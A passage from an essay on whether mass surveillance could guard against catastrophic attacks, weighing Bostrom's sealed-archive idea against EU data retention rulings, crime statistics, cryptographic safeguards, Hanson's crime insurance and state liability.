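The archive would also affect people whose recordings nobody ever opened. It can deter attackers only if they know about it, and then everyone else knows too. Bostrom warns that people who think everything they do is recorded may become guarded and conventional. Sealing the recordings would reassure them only if they trusted the seal.

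Turning the archive into live monitoring would require new software and a new law, but no new tags. Bostrom considers a similar arrangement in which a government builds the full system in advance and keeps it on standby, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Sanchez, a writer who imagined cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez argued that even if officials respected the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful a tool if the wrong people took over.

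### European laws on keeping communications records

European governments have tried a limited version of the sealed archive. In 2006 the European Union required member states to make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records showed details such as who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Police could request them for an investigation.

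The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), writing for two digital-rights groups, explain in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* that the court treats storing the data and looking at it as separate interferences with people's rights. Storing the data is just as serious if nobody ever looks at it. By that reasoning, sealing an archive removes the intrusion of looking at the data but not the intrusion of storing it.

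According to a paper from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, many governments thought strict rules on access could keep a data retention law proportionate. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) report in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that the Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, rejects this view, arguing that safeguards on access cannot make up for missing safeguards on storage.

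The court has gradually allowed exceptions. In 2020 it accepted general retention when a country faces a genuine threat to its national security. In 2024 it accepted general retention of internet addresses, even for investigating minor offences, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can combine the two into a profile. The Court of Justice's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) describes a proposal to go further, made on September 3, 2026, by one of the court's advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar. He suggested that the same kind of separation could justify keeping everyone's traffic and location data. He still thought that the Belgian law in the case broke EU rules, partly because it did not require such separation. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled when the court published it.

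Live monitoring would be harder to justify under these rulings. The court allows programs to scan everyone's traffic and location data only to protect national security and only for a limited time. The programs must use criteria fixed in advance, not criteria produced by machine learning, and a person must review every match. A system that scanned everyone permanently would break the time limit, regardless of how a court ruled on the cameras.

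Europe's experience also shows how limits on storing and using data can weaken. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a scholar who complains that France has turned an emergency exception into the rule, with officials affirming a threat to national security continuously since 1994. French police also appear able to investigate crimes using data that companies stored for national security, although the EU court says that nobody may use stored data for a less important purpose than the original one. Belgium limits some retention to particular areas, but Berthélémy and Lund say those areas cover almost the whole country.

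Lawmakers can also change the rules on data after it has been collected. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, recounts how the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to categorize or delete large amounts of personal data in 2022. A few months later, lawmakers amended Europol's rules so that, under some conditions, it could keep using data it already had. The supervisor sued, but in November 2026 the Court of Justice refused to hear the case because the change did not directly affect the supervisor's legal position. The court therefore did not decide whether the change was lawful.

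### Whether stored records reduce crime

It is hard to show that data retention laws help. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police could not give reliable figures for the number of cases in which the data had been decisive. *General data retention / effects on crime* (2020), from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), collected national figures for crimes committed and solved, but these can change for many reasons besides a retention law. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights said it had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance to the police, but acknowledged that no empirical data had demonstrated this.

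The best evidence so far is *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023). It compares 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019, using differences in when countries introduced and abolished data retention laws. The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026) summarizes a later version with 11 countries. Two years after a law began, property crime was 7 to 8 percent lower, but the laws had no significant effect on violent crime. The share of crimes that police solved rose only slightly, so Maennig attributes most of the reduction to fear of getting caught.

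If that is right, offenders were responding to a risk that had barely changed, as they apparently did with the cameras in Medellín. Maennig warns that the effect may fade as offenders adapt.

The result also depends on the statistical method. With a conventional method, the 2023 paper found property crime about 5 percent *higher* a year after the laws began. Maennig and Wilhelm distrust that figure because the method can give the wrong sign when laws start at different times and work better in some places than others. That is a fair reason to prefer their newer method, which compares regions that have a law with regions that do not have one yet. But by 2010, Austria, Belgium and Slovakia were the only countries in the 2023 version that had not introduced a law, so much of the comparison depends on what happened in those three.

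The laws might still help solve rare and serious crimes, which would hardly show in national statistics. But the records would have to go back far enough. In 2011 figures, about 90 percent of the data police requested was no more than six months old. Italy keeps phone and internet traffic data for six years for terrorism and organized crime, which is long enough to cover a plot like the five-year one behind September 11. Most governments want to keep data for about one year.

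Privacy groups prefer a "quick freeze", in which the authorities order a company to preserve records it already holds for its own business. Austria has no general retention law but lets the authorities freeze records for up to 12 months. A quick freeze avoids building a special archive, but investigators cannot freeze what a company never stored or has already deleted.

EPRS (2026) reports that most experts in a group launched by the Commission agreed that a new EU-wide law was needed. The Commission had hoped to propose one by mid-2026, but in July Mildebrath and González Vidal called its prospects doubtful because at least one influential government had reservations.

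### Stronger seals and the danger of the authority

Encryption could make an archive harder to open than a law alone would. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent organizations must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information they need.

The operators could split the key to the archive among seven organizations, any five of which could unlock it. If each organization wrongly approved 10 percent of improper requests, and they decided independently, only about one improper request in 5,700 would get at least five approvals. If each approved 90 percent of proper requests, the archive would open for 97 percent of them. However, the split would offer almost no protection against a government that could threaten all seven at once.

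The organizations could also limit what a search reveals. Secure multiparty computation lets participants calculate a result without showing one another their data. The organizations could use it to find out which tags had been near both a bombed building and the shop that sold the detonator, without watching any video or seeing where anyone else had been. But the same kind of search could identify everyone who had attended two opposition rallies, so the organizations would have to judge the purpose of each search as well as its form.

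Nielsen proposes aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that it will detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the American intelligence agencies seem to have done, given how much they know about people. He also thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most systems have had little outside oversight. But he does not offer a design, and companies that answer to courts and customers are a poor guide to how a worldwide authority would behave.

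Such an authority could itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that it might protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control every part of life. If the wrong people had a 1 percent chance of taking over the authority each year, they would have about a 40 percent chance over 50 years.

Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He also thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to protect civilization from easily made weapons. That depends on how likely such weapons are, which he leaves open.

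The economist Robin Hanson thought Bostrom had given the downsides too little attention. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he argued that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He applied the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law" to reasoning from very unlikely disasters. He said nobody had shown him data in which individuals or small groups were becoming more destructive over time. That is a good reason not to assume the danger is growing steadily, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery like easy nukes, which would not show up in a trend beforehand.

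### Insurance against crime and mutual transparency

Hanson's own proposal for crime relies mainly on penalties afterwards. In *Who Vouches For You?*, he suggests requiring everyone to have an insurer, or "voucher", that pays any criminal fine they cannot pay themselves. Private bounty hunters would investigate crimes and collect part of the fines. The state would still define crimes, judge accusations and set fines. A longer version, *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, proposes making investigators pay for any harm they do while pursuing a suspect, which would give them a reason to avoid identifying the wrong person.

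People could lower their premiums by accepting prison or exile if caught, or by agreeing beforehand to a curfew, an ankle bracelet or email monitoring by their insurer. Friends could also agree to share punishment if any of them committed a crime, so each would have a reason to restrain the others.

This is a clever answer to Shavell's problem of offenders who cannot pay, but it would not work for the largest harms. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the fine for killing a million people would be $10 trillion, which no insurer could pay.

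It might not avoid mass surveillance either. Suppose anyone could destroy a city, one client in 145 million did so each year, and an insurer had $100 billion to lose. Its expected loss would be about $690 a year per client. Monitoring at Bostrom's price of $140 would pay for itself if it prevented about a fifth of the attacks. Insurers would therefore offer a discount to anyone who wore a tag, and people without much money might have little choice but to wear one.

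A reader objected that insurers would prefer not to watch their clients, because bounty hunters might use the recordings to convict those clients. Hanson's plan partly addresses this by fining people more if they choose more privacy. If privacy halves the chance of conviction, doubling the fine keeps the expected penalty the same, but only if the insurer can afford to pay it.

The writer David Brin proposed a different safeguard in *The Transparent Society* (1998), which Nielsen cites alongside a critical reply by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Brin thought that cameras would spread regardless of the law, and that the best protection was to let ordinary people watch the authorities in return. Schneier replied that mutual openness does not make people equal, because a police officer who learns your name can arrest you, and you gain no such power by learning the officer's name.

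Brin's idea is most useful for supervising the people who run an archive. They could publish a permanent log of every search and the reason for it, after a delay long enough to protect investigations. Citizens could then discover abuses, though they would still need courts or elections capable of punishing the abusers. Opening the archive itself to everyone would be far more dangerous, because it would help stalkers find their victims and show would-be attackers how others had built their weapons.

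### Making states answer for their territory

Another way to avoid a single worldwide authority is to hold each government responsible for attacks from its territory and let it decide how to prevent them. There are old precedents. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships that British shipyards had built. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in its waters, reasoning that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

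The Albanian case depended on what the government knew, and a rule like that gives governments a reason not to look too closely. A stricter rule would hold them responsible whether or not they knew, but then a government that feared ruin over one citizen's crime might monitor everyone. That surveillance would be national instead of global, and some countries might find milder methods, such as licensing laboratories.

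Bostrom doubts that the world could leave this choice to each country if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions. He compares a country that refused to prevent such attacks, even out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Punishing the country after an attack would be too late. The threat of punishment might also encourage attacks by people who hated its government, since they could get it punished by releasing a pathogen from its territory.

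### When later identification is enough

Bostrom accepts accountability after the fact for polluters because it is tolerable if a few escape. By the same test, identifying attackers afterwards can replace interception if society can absorb the attacks that still happen, including those by people who ignore the threat of punishment. Most other potential attackers must also expect to lose more than they gain, which requires that the records and the punisher survive the attack and that investigators find the right person often enough without accusing many innocent people.

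Burglary meets these conditions. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 burglaries a year, each costing the victim $5,000. The total loss is $5 million, while tags for everyone would cost $140 million. The tags would prevent other crimes too, but DNA registers and ordinary detective work can already deter many burglars, and the city could tolerate the burglaries that remained.

A pathogen that could end civilization fails the first condition. In the earlier example, perfect attribution reduced the number of capable attackers from 800 to eight, but one attacker would be enough to end civilization. The punisher might also not survive, and after billions of deaths there might be no courts or investigators left to open the archive.

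Interception is therefore necessary in that case, unless governments can keep people from getting the weapon or protect the public from the disease. But it works much better alongside deterrence. If deterrence leaves only eight plotters and police catch each with 99 percent probability, there is about an 8 percent chance that at least one gets through. Without deterrence, there would be 800 plotters, and the same police force would almost certainly miss at least one. To reduce the risk to 8 percent, it would have to catch each plotter with 99.99 percent probability.

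Governments may get some of this protection without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States has also vetted people who work with dangerous pathogens. Bostrom points out that attackers could look for a country with weaker rules, and that controls on samples do little to control knowledge. Still, such measures affect thousands of laboratories rather than billions of homes. They would not help against a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, because almost every home contains all three.
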